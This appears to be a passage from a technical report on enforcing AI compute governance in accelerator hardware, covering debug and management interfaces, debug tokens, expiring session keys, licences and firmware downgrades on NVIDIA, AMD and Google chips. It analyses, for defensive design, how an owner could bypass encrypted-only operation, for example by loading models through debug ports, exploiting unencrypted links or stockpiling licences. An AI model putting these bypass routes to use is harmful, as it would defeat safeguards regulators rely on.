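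Replacing the signing key after a leak would protect new chips but might not protect old ones, because an owner could keep the instruction to reject the old key from reaching them, as with revocation lists for security processors. Preventing leaks therefore matters more than revoking keys. The maker can keep the key in a secure module and use different keys for different chip models, so that one leak affects fewer accelerators. As with pairing approvals, the boot ROM could require a second signature from a regulator or another government, so that neither a thief with one key nor the maker alone could release permissive firmware.

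The maker may also have legitimate reasons to sign permissive firmware, such as testing new chips or diagnosing failures. A government might ask for unrestricted accelerators for its own use, or order the maker to supply them. If the permissive firmware works on every chip of the same model, a single leaked copy has the same effect as a leaked key. Such a leak is a realistic concern because the workshop that moved RTX 4090 chips to larger boards relied on leaked, modified firmware, although the RTX 4090 is a gaming card.

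An approved exception should therefore name one accelerator by its identity key, which the boot ROM should check before running the firmware. Requiring a second signature would prevent the maker from granting exceptions alone. For long-term exceptions, changing the security processor's rules would be better. Petrie and colleagues suggest licences that let trusted owners exceed the default limit on a training run. The accelerator could then keep refusing plaintext, and the maker would not have to sign permissive firmware for those owners.

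## Debug, test and management interfaces

An accelerator that accepts only encrypted data on PCIe and NVLink still has other connections, which engineers use to test the chip, monitor it, update its firmware and diagnose failures. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Design Specification v1.5* (2022) describes a standard accelerator module that plugs into a server through two connectors with 688 pins each. Besides the main data links, the pins provide a debug port, a management bus, an optional serial console and optional signals that switch the module into manufacturing, test or firmware-recovery mode. Another 15 pins are labelled only "TEST", so the maker decides what they do.

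| Interface | What it normally reaches | Speed | Usual lock in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTAG, the standard debug and test port | Registers, memory and the running program | About 1 MB/s | Disabled, often with a way to reopen it |
| Serial console | Text commands and messages | 11.5 kB/s | Disabled or restricted |
| Management bus (SMBus) | Temperatures, power, settings and firmware updates | Up to 125 kB/s | Limited commands, signed firmware |
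| Firmware flash, a memory chip beside the accelerator | Start-up firmware and stored settings | A few megabytes, rewritten in a minute or so | Signature and version checks at start-up |
| Second host link, or chip-to-chip link to a CPU | Much the same as the main host link | Tens or hundreds of GB/s | Encryption or a firewall, if the maker includes them |

The console and management bus speeds in the table are calculated from the specified rates of 115,200 baud and 1 MHz. The specification gives no rate for JTAG, so the JTAG speed is based on an assumed 8 MHz clock that moves one bit per tick.

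Other makers use similar connections. According to AMD's *Alveo Card Out-of-Band Management Specification for Server BMC*, the server manages Alveo accelerator cards over a bus in the same edge connector that carries PCIe. Moving a card to another slot therefore changes both its management connection and its data link.

### Changing a setting

Some of these connections could carry a forbidden job's data. Others could change the setting that makes the accelerator require encryption, and even a slow connection is enough for that. A 100-byte command takes about 9 milliseconds at the serial console's speed. If that command returned the accelerator to ordinary operation, the PCIe link would carry all other traffic at full speed. Changing one of the module's mode signals takes even less data, because each signal is a single wire.

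NVIDIA's protected mode is a stored setting of this kind, and an attacker may be able to reach it through the management controller. Besides reading temperatures, the controller can install firmware on modules that follow the Open Compute Project design. The Open Compute Project's *OCP GPU and Accelerators RAS Requirements* also cover error injection through the management system, which lets operators deliberately cause faults to test how a server handles them.

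Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's developer-tools mode keeps every encryption path on and only reopens the performance counters, but NVIDIA's developer site describes the mode as running with security protections disabled. An auditor would need to know which protections are disabled before deciding whether an encrypted-only accelerator could include the mode.

### What a slow connection could support

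Even a port that carries 1 MB/s can be fast enough for running a trained model, as the earlier example of a 70 GB model showed. Loading 100 GB of weights, which fit in one Blackwell GPU, would take about 28 hours at that speed and 23 days at 50 kB/s.

These figures assume that the connection can write to the accelerator's memory and start work there. A debug port can normally do both, since the Open Compute Project lists writing to memory and altering a program's flow as capabilities of intrusive debugging. A management bus usually can't, so an owner would first need a flaw in the firmware or a command the maker left in.

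A token, the unit of text a language model produces, takes about four bytes. Once the model is loaded, sending 50 tokens a second to each of ten users therefore takes only 2 kB/s.

| Use | Data that must cross | At 1 MB/s | At 50 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load a 100 GB model | 100 GB, once | 28 hours | 23 days |
| Answer ten users at once | 2 kB/s | Easily | Easily |
| Send 100 million tokens of text for fine-tuning | 0.4 GB | 7 minutes | 2.2 hours |
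| Share one gradient in joint training of a model with 7 billion weights | 14 GB | 3.9 hours | 3.2 days |

The 23-day wait is a weak deterrent. The accelerator loses its memory when the power fails, but most loads would finish, because the interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training work out at about one per GPU every five years. An owner could also load thousands of accelerators in parallel if each had its own connection.

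Running a model too large for one accelerator is harder but still possible. Suppose the owner divides the model's layers among eight accelerators, and each layer passes 8,192 two-byte numbers to the next for every token. Each token then requires seven transfers of 16 kB, which take about 2.3 seconds in total at 50 kB/s or 0.1 seconds at 1 MB/s. The lower speed would frustrate chatbot users but might be acceptable for overnight work.

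Low bandwidth especially hinders joint training. If a run has 100,000 steps and the GPUs share a 14 GB gradient at each step, the transfers alone would take 44 years at 1 MB/s. Yin and Wang measured NVLink at 510 GB/s, about 500,000 times that rate and 10 million times the rate of a 50 kB/s bus.

Even this protection depends on how often the owner's GPUs exchange data. If each GPU worked alone for 500 steps between exchanges, the same run would need only 200 exchanges, or 32 days of transfers at 1 MB/s. The model might learn less from each step, but slow connections could support joint training of small models. For a model with a trillion weights, each exchange would be 2 TB and the transfers would take almost 13 years. No single accelerator could hold a model of that size either.

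A slow connection that reaches memory would therefore defeat a ban on running models or fine-tuning small ones, but not a limit on very large training runs.

If an approved session leaves a model in memory, the owner may also be able to skip the slow loading and only have to start a different program through a debug port. To prevent this, the accelerator should erase its memory whenever a session ends or debug access opens.

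### Fast connections outside the encrypted set

Management interfaces are not always slow. Management components exchange messages over a protocol called MCTP. *MCTP and PLDM Enhacements for OCP Use Cases*, a presentation from DMTF (the standards body behind SPDM), lists USB and PCIe among the connections that can carry MCTP. The Open Compute Project module also has two management links that join neighbouring modules in a ring, and the maker chooses their speed. At 1 Gb/s, such a link could load 100 GB in about 13 minutes.

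The same module has a high-speed link that makers can use to reach other accelerators or as a second connection to the host. With 16 lanes of PCIe 5.0, it could load 100 GB in less than two seconds. If this second host link accepted plaintext, data could bypass the encryption on the first.

NVIDIA's GB200 board connects its CPU to the GPUs through a chip-to-chip version of NVLink with a nominal speed of 900 GB/s. The owner runs the software on that CPU, so an unencrypted link would let them use the GPUs without any rewiring. A security processor on the PCIe or network connection would have no control over this traffic. The protected modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur described in August 2025 require an Intel or AMD CPU, so they do not cover the GB200's own CPU. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin rack encrypts every bus between its GPUs and CPUs. That should prevent the owner from using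 the GPUs this way, as long as they cannot supply the keys.

### Locks on current products

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block every management path that could reach a customer's data, and the remaining paths reveal only the card's general health. The GPUs also disable JTAG in confidential mode. Since the owner can turn confidential mode off, a governance scheme would need a JTAG lock that does not depend on that mode.

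These locks matter because the H100 does not encrypt its memory. Gu and colleagues explain that it relies entirely on access controls to protect it, since NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip's package. Anyone who got a debug port working could read and write plaintext, even if the main links were encrypted.

The Open Compute Project requires makers to disable intrusive debugging for remote users, but allows them to reopen it with either a cryptographically signed token or physical access. Requiring physical access is sensible against remote hackers but useless against an owner who has the machine on site. The module detects whether a debugger is physically present from a signal on the server's baseboard, and the owner can replace the baseboard. An encrypted-only accelerator would therefore have to require the token in every case.

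Manufacturers can also misconfigure debug locks in products already on sale. In September 2025, NVIDIA disclosed two flaws in its HGX and DGX servers that could let an attacker select an unsafe level of debug access. One, described in NIST's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* (2025), came from a misconfiguration of the LS10, an NVSwitch chip. The other, described in CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025), came from a misconfiguration of the start-up firmware on Hopper systems and affected every version up to 1.7.1. NVIDIA lists denial of service as the possible consequence of both, so they are not evidence that an attacker could have read memory or run programs.

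Signature checks stop an owner from installing altered firmware, but they may not cover settings stored beside it in flash. The Open Compute Project also requires a recovery copy of an earlier firmware version known to work, and rollback protection against outdated versions. If the maker blocks a flawed version, it has to replace any recovery copy of that version first. Otherwise the accelerator may be unable to start after a failed update.

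### Lifecycle states

Chip makers often control debug access through lifecycle states, which the chip records in one-time fuses so that it can only move to a later state. An encrypted-only accelerator could have four states:

| State | Debug and test access | Useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Factory test | Full | Unrestricted, so that the maker can test every part |
| Production | Closed, unless a signed token opens part of it | Only over encrypted links |
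| Returned for analysis | Full | Very little, with keys erased and most computing units off |
| Retired | None | None |

A chip stolen during factory testing would work as an unrestricted accelerator, so the maker should count chips at this stage and move them to the production state before they leave the test site.

The "returned" state is also risky, because an owner might put a healthy chip into it to open the debug port. Erasing the identity key stops the chip from authenticating as a production device, but the owner could still use it with unencrypted links. The chip must therefore also lose most of its computing power. If only one of a Blackwell GPU's 192 computing units worked at a time, 10,000 chips in this state would have the computing power of about 52 normal ones. The maker could still test each unit in turn.

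Permanently disconnecting the debug port in the production state would be safer, because there would be no token to steal or signing key to leak. But the maker could then learn little about why a chip had failed, and a defect affecting thousands of accelerators might go unexplained. A compromise would be to disconnect the functions that control programs or write to memory, and keep those that report errors and test results.

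### Debug tokens

Authenticated debug keeps a chip's debug port closed until the chip receives permission issued specifically for it. The chip first sends its identity and, as in pairing, a fresh random number to prevent replays. An authority then signs a token that includes both and specifies what access to allow. The chip checks the signature before allowing any access.

NVIDIA already uses debug tokens. Its *mlxtokengenerator* describes a tool that prepares token files for network cards and switches, ready for signing and installation. GB200 compute trays also accept tokens. Under NVIDIA's *Operational Security Requirements*, the operator must remove the token after use and reset the storage of the tray's CPU and management controllers. This is reasonable for an operator who wants a secure machine, but in a governance scheme the owner would have a strong incentive to leave the token in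 place. The accelerator should therefore cancel it automatically at the next restart or after a short time.

While a token is active, the accelerator should also hold no session keys and do only the work the diagnosis requires. A token that unlocked every interface would amount to the permissive firmware that the maker should avoid signing, so it should require the same second signature from a regulator or another government.

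Attestation could also help detect a chip that has been opened for debugging. Gu and colleagues report that the H100 measures certain security fuses and derives its attestation key partly from the result. If those fuses recorded the debug state, a chip opened for debugging would have a different key, and the security processor could refuse to start a session with it. This would not help if the open debug port already let the owner work without a session.

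### Repairs and returned chips

At Meta's interruption rate, a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would have about 54 interruptions a day. Most would not require access to the inside of the chip. According to NVIDIA's documentation, operators can already collect self-test reports and logs from the roots of trust through the management controller. NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* also lists signed firmware measurements and hardware check results. If one interruption in ten required a debug token, the authority would approve about five a day, which seems manageable even if each approval needs two signatures.

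Some chips will still have to go back to the maker. The "returned" state is permanent, so the owner loses the accelerator even if the fault is in a cheap board part. Technicians should therefore check the ordinary logs and replace board parts first.

A fault that appears only when the whole chip is under load is harder to diagnose, because a chip with most of its units off cannot reproduce it. The maker could examine a few affected chips at full power in a supervised laboratory, using a token for each one, and destroy them afterwards. This would be slower and more expensive than current practice, and a maker might reasonably object if a serious defect were spreading through its customers' data centres.

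### Management traffic through the security processor

The security processor could also control the management connections. MCTP can carry SPDM, so the accelerator and the security processor could open a protected session over the management bus and use it for firmware updates and settings changes. The accelerator would ignore such commands from any other source, so the server's ordinary management controller would have to send them through the security processor.

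This is a much easier job than encrypting NVLink. At 75 operations per byte, the estimate from Petrie and Aarne, encrypting a full management bus takes

125,000 × 75 ≈ 9.4 million operations per second,

which a small microcontroller can do. The security processor could therefore inspect every management command, even in a scheme where it only issues keys for the main links.

The security processor and the management controller might be the same chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting flexHEG's logic in the Datacenter Secure Control Module, a standard plug-in card that holds a server's management controller. NVIDIA's NVL72 trays use a slightly smaller version with the same electrical connections. But an owner can easily swap a plug-in card, so the accelerator would have to authenticate it like any other security processor.

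A few messages have to work without an encrypted session. Emergency signals that cut power or report overheating can stay unencrypted, because they can only slow the accelerator or shut it down. An accelerator with damaged firmware may be unable to open a session, so it would have to accept replacement firmware in plaintext. The replacement would need a valid signature and an acceptable version number, and the accelerator would do no other work until the new firmware was running.

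## Session keys that expire

An accelerator that works only over encrypted links needs a valid session key to receive work and return results. If every key expires after a set period, the security processor can withdraw permission by not renewing the key. The links close when the key expires.

Expiring keys remove an advantage that owners usually get from controlling the cables. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. Blocking messages protects such a chip from a shutdown order, but a chip that needs regular renewals stops if its owner blocks them.

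### Expiry, licences and revocation

| | Expiring session key | Licence checked in the accelerator | Revoked identity key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | The links | The computing units | New sessions with the revoked device |
| If the owner blocks all messages | The key lapses | The licence runs out | The device keeps working, because the revocation never arrives |
| How to restore use | A new key or an extension from the security processor | A new licence | A new identity, or pairing with another device |
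| What the accelerator has to do | Count down and delete the key | Check the licence, measure use and halt | Obtain a current revocation list |

Expiry suits permission that may be withdrawn and later restored. A scheme probably also needs revocation for devices that nobody should trust again, such as a security processor whose key has leaked. Without revocation, a thief with that key could keep renewing sessions.

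### Why encryption sets no useful limit by itself

AES-GCM needs a new nonce for every message, so a link has to change keys before its message counter repeats. A PCIe connection that carries 64 GB/s in each direction, in packets of 256 bytes, sends 250 million packets a second. A 32-bit counter would run out in

2³² / (2.5 × 10⁸) ≈ 17 seconds,

and a 64-bit counter in

2⁶⁴ / (2.5 × 10⁸) ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

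or about 2,300 years. PCIe IDE uses a 64-bit counter, so in practice the counter never forces a key change, and the standard gives a key no expiry date.

According to a 2011 IEEE document on Ethernet encryption, a 32-bit counter would run out within seconds on a 400 Gb/s link. A software upgrade could suspend key renewal for about 60 seconds, during which the link might use up its counter and stop.

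Keys also wear out slowly. The IRTF, a research group for internet standards, uses "key lifetime" for the amount of data that one key can safely encrypt. For AES in this mode, an eavesdropper's advantage in telling the ciphertext from random noise is at most about

(number of 16-byte blocks)² / 2¹²⁹.

At 64 GB/s, the attacker's advantage is roughly 1 in 6 billion after a day and 1 in 43,000 after a year. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions* include a threshold for changing keys, expressed as this kind of "attacker advantage". A heavily used key still works, so the link stays open but becomes slightly less secure.

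The technical limit on session keys in NVIDIA's GPUs does little to restrain an owner. NVIDIA's *Hopper Confidential Compute Release Notes* (2024) warn that transfers fail once the H100 has used up its nonces. The nonces are 96 bits long, and a full 96-bit counter would never run out in practice, so presumably only part of each nonce counts messages. The first release could not change keys during a session, and according to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* (2025), Protected PCIe and Blackwell's single-GPU mode still couldn't in August 2025. When the nonces run out, restarting the virtual machine produces new keys without anyone's approval. A useful expiry date therefore has to be set by policy, and someone has to enforce it.

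### If the owner removes the processor mid-session

If the security processor only supplies keys, the two ends of a link can keep communicating after it is removed, whereas removing a processor that re-encrypts the traffic cuts the links at once. The processor could tell the accelerator to stop using a key, and CHIPS Alliance's *IDE_KM*, open-source code for managing PCIe keys, includes an error for a failed "stop" command. But an owner can block that command or unplug the processor before it sends one.

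The accelerator therefore has to enforce the deadline. It would receive a time limit with each key, count down, and delete the key at zero unless the external processor had sent an authenticated extension. An expiring key resembles a licence in that both depend on a counter inside the accelerator. The main difference is that the external processor still decides whether the work qualifies for an extension.

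Closing the links doesn't stop work that is already loaded. Suppose an H100 holds a model with a billion weights and 10 GB of text, or about 2.5 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so one pass through the text needs

6 × 10⁹ × 2.5 × 10⁹ = 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations,

which is about two hours at the chip's peak 8-bit rate and longer in practice. The owner can't use the result while it is stuck in the accelerator's memory, but could collect it in the next approved session if the memory survived until then.

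A larger problem arises if the NVLink keys outlast the host keys. The 72 GPUs in a rack could hold several terabytes of weights and text between them and keep training for a long time without a host. All of an accelerator's keys should therefore expire at the same moment, and its computing units should halt too. One way to halt them is Petrie's 2025 design, which spreads thousands of small "security blocks" through the chip, each controlling an essential function such as addition or data routing. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

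The accelerator also has to handle the data left in memory when a session key expires. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) explains that if the driver shuts down the GPU's state in confidential mode, the session keys are lost, and the GPU accepts no new session until a reset has wiped it. This is secure, but if a renewal arrived a minute late, the owner would lose all work since the last saved copy. It would be better to freeze the memory at expiry, resume if the same processor renews the same session, and wipe the memory before any other session begins.

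### Offline licensing and flexHEG's periodic licences

The most detailed design for a licence inside the accelerator comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. A regulator signs a small file that contains a device ID, a licence ID and a number of clock cycles. The accelerator's firmware then works as follows:

1. At start-up, or when the previous allowance runs out, it looks for a stored licence.
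2. It checks the regulator's signature, that the device ID is its own, and that the licence ID is higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the licence ID permanently and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It subtracts cycles as the chip runs, and halts at zero until it finds another valid licence.

The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. In 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version would take six months, because an H100 already seems to have the necessary security features.

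The permanent record is a weak point. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because an owner could restore an old copy and reuse a licence. One-time fuses are safer, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds available. With 100 fuses and one licence per fuse, each licence would have to last 18 days for the chip to work for five years. The chip also loses any unused allowance when it powers off, so an accelerator that restarted once a week would use up 100 fuses in less than two years.

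Alternatively, the accelerator can send the regulator a fresh random number and accept only a licence that contains it. The 2024 design used this method as a fallback, but the 2025 security blocks use it as their main method. Their allowance is zero at power-on, so they need no permanent record. Expiring session keys don't need one either, because they are lost when the power goes off and every new session starts with a fresh exchange.

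FlexHEG puts the check in the guarantee processor and adds a minimum version number to each licence. The processor blocks the accelerator if it has gone too long without a licence or if its rules are older than the minimum. This stops owners from declining to install stricter rules, as they could if updates were voluntary. Petrie and Aarne note that with three-month licences, an owner could still ignore a new rule for up to three months.

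A minimum version could also cover the accelerator's firmware, since the security processor can read the version from an attestation before it extends a key. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* already lists downgrading from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier as unsupported. Those older versions have the debug misconfiguration disclosed in September 2025. Requiring 1.8.0 for renewal would give owners a deadline to stop using the flawed versions.

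### Clocks and counters

A deadline can depend on time, on clock cycles or on traffic:

| What the chip counts | How an owner might stretch the permission | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | Slow or stop the clock | Needs a trusted clock, and a battery if it must run while the power is off |
| Clock cycles | Leave the chip idle and save the allowance | Permission may last much longer than intended |
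| Packets on the link | Choose work that needs little traffic | Hardly limits running a trained model |

The link already counts packets, but expiring a key after a set number of them wouldn't reliably limit how long the key lasts. A key with enough packets for one day at 64 GB/s could carry about 5.5 million GB. An owner who had loaded a model and needed only 2 kB/s for questions and answers could keep using that key for tens of thousands of years.

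A session key's lifetime is better limited by an allowance of clock cycles. If the cycle counter runs on the same clock as the computing units, an owner who slows the counter also slows the computation. Petrie (2024) suggests comparing several of the chip's clocks and discarding the remaining allowance if they disagree. The counter should run whenever the chip has power, even when idle, so that an owner can save up the allowance only by leaving the accelerator unused.

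A permission from an outside authority that is valid for weeks is harder for the security processor to enforce, because the processor has to know how much time has passed even after a power cut. This requires a protected clock and a battery. Without them, the processor could treat every restart as the end of the permission and ask for a new one, which is safe but makes a power cut much more disruptive. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports as a check on owners who save up cycles, though somebody has to verify them.

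### Air-gapped data centres and stockpiled permissions

Some data centres keep their accelerators off the internet for security. Renewals can still reach them, because a signed file works however it arrives. Under the 2024 design, the owner could email a list of device IDs to the regulator and carry the licences back. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also allows manual check-ins.

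Petrie and Aarne propose data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction, so that licences can enter without anything leaving. But a diode stops the accelerator from sending out its random number, so the authority has to issue permissions that don't depend on one.

Sending out the random numbers also creates a security risk, because they look the same as encrypted data. Petrie's 2025 design sends out about 10 kB per chip for each renewal, or 1 GB for 100,000 chips, and a guard could not tell whether that gigabyte contained part of a stolen model. A security processor that needed one 16-byte number per accelerator would send only 1.6 MB.

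Permissions without random numbers are also easy to stockpile. If an authority issued a year of monthly licences in advance and then decided to stop a dangerous project, the owner could keep it running until the licences ran out. Under the 2024 design, regulators would issue more licences only after receiving an attestation that the owner has used the old ones. A random number gives stronger protection, because the owner can't request next month's permission before the chip has generated next month's number. Air-gapped sites must therefore either export a little data at each renewal or hold permissions that the authority can't take back.

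### How long a permission should last

A single lifetime would have to be short, so that an owner who removes the processor gains little, but also long, so that a network fault doesn't stop a data centre. Using two lifetimes mostly resolves this conflict. The security processor could extend the accelerator's keys every ten minutes over a local connection, while its own permission from the authority lasted for days.

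An extension only has to reset the countdown, not change the key. Avoiding key changes matters until makers fix the IDE flaw that the CERT Coordination Center traced to incomplete re-keying, because each change could let old packets through.

For the outer permission, suppose that 100,000 H100s each renew halfway through, and that the authority then refuses all further renewals:

| Permission lasts | Renewals needed | Longest harmless outage | Operations still possible after a refusal |
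|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 56 a second | 30 minutes | 5 × 10²³ |
| 1 day | 2 a second | 12 hours | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 week | 1 every 3 seconds | 3.5 days | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| 90 days | 1 every 39 seconds | 45 days | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

The last column assumes peak 8-bit speed and an average of three-quarters of the permission remaining. Petrie and Aarne give 10²⁶ operations as an example limit for one training run. A week-long permission would leave almost that many operations available, so a regulator who wanted to stop a run already under way would probably prefer a day-long one. The number of renewals is manageable in every case.

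### What renewal does to reliability

The 466 interruptions in Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run work out at one every 2.8 hours. If each of its 16,000 GPUs had also had a security processor that ran for a million hours on average between failures, the run would have had

16,000 × 54 × 24 / 10⁶ ≈ 21

more interruptions, an increase of about 4%. The million hours is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 100,000 hours the increase would be about 207 interruptions, or 44%, which developers would certainly notice.

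Failed renewals add to this. With one renewal per GPU per hour and a one-in-a-million chance that each fails, the same run would have had another 21 interruptions, or about one if renewals were daily. Retrying prevents nearly all of these, as long as the processor starts each renewal early enough to try again and the attempts fail independently.

If the authority stops responding, every accelerator that depends on it eventually stops, whereas a broken processor stops only one job, which can restart on spare hardware.

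### When the authority fails or is attacked

Petrie's 2025 paper considers what happens if someone destroys the authority's signing keys. Every accelerator would run out of permission and none could get more, so the chips would be permanently useless. Encrypted backups in several places reduce that risk, but each backup could also be stolen, and a thief could sign unlimited permissions. Using different keys for different batches of chips limits the damage if keys are destroyed or stolen.

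Requiring several signatures, as with pairing approvals, helps against theft and coercion, but it can also make renewals less reliable. Suppose there are five signatories and each is unreachable 1% of the time, independently of the others. If all five have to sign, renewals are impossible for

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

of the time, or about 18 days a year. If any three are enough, the figure falls to about five minutes a year. Most of those 18 days would probably be short outages that a week-long permission could absorb. A political dispute is different, because it could last for months.

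Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI hardware by withholding operating licences. They don't expect states to use the veto regularly, but it would give a state that was falling behind some leverage to negotiate a slowdown or a share of the technology. The licences would need every bloc's signature, which makes an accidental shutdown far more likely than if any one state could grant them.

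Petrie recommends permissions that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup, so that operators have time to restore communication. A grace period after the deadline would have to limit what the accelerator can do, because otherwise it would just be a longer permission. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* mentions running at reduced capacity after a licence expires. Petrie and Aarne consider a fallback of this kind that no later update could take away. They warn that if it had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation.

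A narrower grace period might be enough for most failures. After the deadline, the accelerator could let the approved host copy out its memory but accept no new data or programs. Copying 80 GB takes about seven seconds at the 12 GB/s that Yin and Wang measured between a protected GPU and its host. Even if slow storage stretched this to several minutes, the owner would lose some time but keep the work, and would gain almost no extra computation.

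## Adding encrypted-only operation to accelerators already in use

Expiring keys, like pairing and debug locks, work only if the accelerator enforces them. Data centres already hold large numbers of accelerators that don't. A firmware update could turn one of these chips into an encrypted-only accelerator if three things are true:

1. The chip has circuits that can encrypt every useful link at close to full speed.
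2. Its firmware can make encryption compulsory.
3. The owner cannot return to older firmware that accepts plaintext.

A firmware update can probably make encryption compulsory on accelerators that already have encryption circuits, but it cannot add those circuits to accelerators that lack them. Preventing a return to older firmware that allows unencrypted links also requires permanent storage on the chip for a minimum version number.

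### Readiness by product

| Accelerator | Link encryption circuits | Compulsory encryption | Return to older firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | None for PCIe; none documented for NVLink | No encrypted mode to enforce | Unknown |
| NVIDIA Hopper | Documented for host traffic; none documented for NVLink | Owner can turn the mode off | Officially unsupported from version 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier; unknown whether the chip blocks it |
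| NVIDIA Blackwell | Documented for host traffic and NVLink | Owner can turn the mode off | Server has a forced-downgrade option; the GPU's own limits are unknown |
| NVIDIA Rubin (NVL72 rack) | Documented for every bus | Unknown | Unknown |
| AMD Instinct MI200 series | None documented between GPUs | None documented | AMD's tool installs older versions |
| AMD Instinct MI455X | Documented between GPUs; unclear for the CPU link | Optional; unknown whether it can be locked on | Unknown |
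| Google TPU, seventh generation | None documented | None documented | Unknown |

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with Hopper, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, so the A100 has no such mode to switch on. Rubin looks the most promising, since VentureBeat reports encryption on every bus in the rack and NVIDIA lists it as in full production. However, neither source mentions a setting that the owner cannot change.

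AMD's MI455X has what AMD describes as an optional encryption unit in its GPU-to-GPU links. The chip also has a 256 GB/s connection to AMD's own CPUs. AMD promises "Trusted I/O" for the system as a whole but doesn't specify whether that includes encrypting the CPU connection. For earlier Instinct GPUs, elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* describes a weaker arrangement in which the CPU extends its protection to the GPU over PCIe, but the GPU has no protected environment of its own.

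A Google representative told elsiejang1 in October 2025 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the accelerator. Seventh-generation TPUs have a root of trust and secure boot, so Google could at least control which firmware they run. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* now lists a later model, the TPU 8tx, for "secure and confidential inference", marked as coming soon.

### Circuits that NVIDIA switched on after sale

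NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell GPU, shows that a maker can activate encryption circuits in chips it has already sold. NVIDIA's firmware for its DGX B200 servers dates from early 2025, but in August 2025 the company still limited each confidential virtual machine to one B200. A later driver added encrypted NVLink, as a user confirmed in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* The cloud company Corvex had encrypted NVLink in production by 3 March 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems*.

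The GPUs needed new firmware as well as a new driver. The August 2025 release notes require later firmware for confidential mode than the version in the DGX B200's April bundle. Hopper GPUs also needed updates. *Firmware update on H100 GPU* describes early customers whose H100s had firmware too old for confidential computing and who had to get an update from their vendors. Hopper's mode for eight GPUs also arrived later, and NVIDIA required firmware 1.7.0 and a new driver for it.

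All these customers wanted the new feature. To make encryption compulsory, NVIDIA would also have to make the GPU ignore the stored setting that turns protection off. An update could do this if signed firmware reads the setting at start-up, but may not be able to if a fixed circuit reads it. NVIDIA would also have to move the "ready" check from the driver into the GPU, since an owner can replace the driver.

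Requiring the present mode would also slow large clusters. The August 2025 notes list GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards read GPU memory directly, as incompatible with confidential computing, so traffic between servers would have to pass through the host. Yin and Wang measured that protected route at 12 GB/s on a B300, whereas a current network card can carry up to 100 GB/s. Petrie and Aarne expect that NVIDIA may have to allow direct access anyway to make confidential computing efficient across several machines.

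### Chips without the circuits

Software can encrypt data on a chip with no encryption circuits, but it would probably be too slow for NVLink. The earlier estimate that encrypting an H100's NVLink traffic takes 3% of its computing power assumes that encryption can use the chip's peak 8-bit rate. That rate comes from circuits that multiply matrices, and AES needs other operations. Software would have to use the slower general-purpose units. If those units managed a fiftieth of the peak rate, encrypting all NVLink traffic would take

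900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵ / 50) ≈ 1.7

times their full capacity. NVLink would then run at less than 60% of its normal speed, and those units would have no time left for AI work.

Software encryption is also incomplete because the chip has to start the decryption program before it can decrypt anything. It must therefore accept at least one unencrypted command, and an owner could use the same route to start a different program. For accelerators without their own protection, elsiejang1 describes a fallback from Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs that connects a protected environment on the CPU to the accelerator. Its designers concede that it is not fully secure, and an owner could still connect the accelerator to another CPU.

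For such chips, a firmware update that adds a licence is probably more useful than one that adds link encryption. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing the licence only if software on the host provides evidence that the work followed the rules. Very little data then has to cross the link securely, so the lack of fast encryption circuits matters much less.

### Blocking a return to older firmware

Owners sometimes have good reasons to reinstall old firmware, such as a bug in the new version, and manufacturers help them do it. AMD's tool for the MI200 series can install any of several earlier releases (AMD, 2025). NVIDIA (2025) documents a way to force a downgrade on DGX B200 servers using the administrator's password, and the 2026 table of contents for its H100 and H200 guide still lists a chapter on forced downgrades.

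These options don't prove that the GPUs accept every old version, because the server's management controller may send an old file that the GPU then rejects. NVIDIA has already made some updates one-way. According to its *Known Issues*, rolling back from firmware bundle 26.07.2 fails for the retimers, small chips that clean up PCIe signals, because of a deliberate design limitation.

For the GPU itself, it matters whether anyone can raise the minimum firmware version after sale. NVIDIA's automotive chips store this minimum in fuses, a method NVIDIA calls "ratcheting". NVIDIA sets its own ratchet fuses on the production line, and software cannot change them later. If data-centre GPUs worked the same way, an update could not stop an owner from returning to firmware that the chip accepted when it left the factory.

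Hopper GPUs have some fuses that NVIDIA's tools can program in the field. An attestation advisory from NVIDIA describes diagnostics that permanently turn off faulty memory channels this way. It is unknown whether any spare fuses could hold a minimum firmware version, and flash memory would not be a substitute.

### Getting the update to an unwilling owner

NVIDIA does not push firmware to its customers' servers. Owners of DGX H100 and H200 systems have to download it from a support portal and install it on the whole GPU tray at once. The work is manageable. NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.2* lists about 85 minutes for one server's CPU tray, and the update tool can handle several servers in parallel. But owners have little reason to install an update that restricts how they can use their servers.

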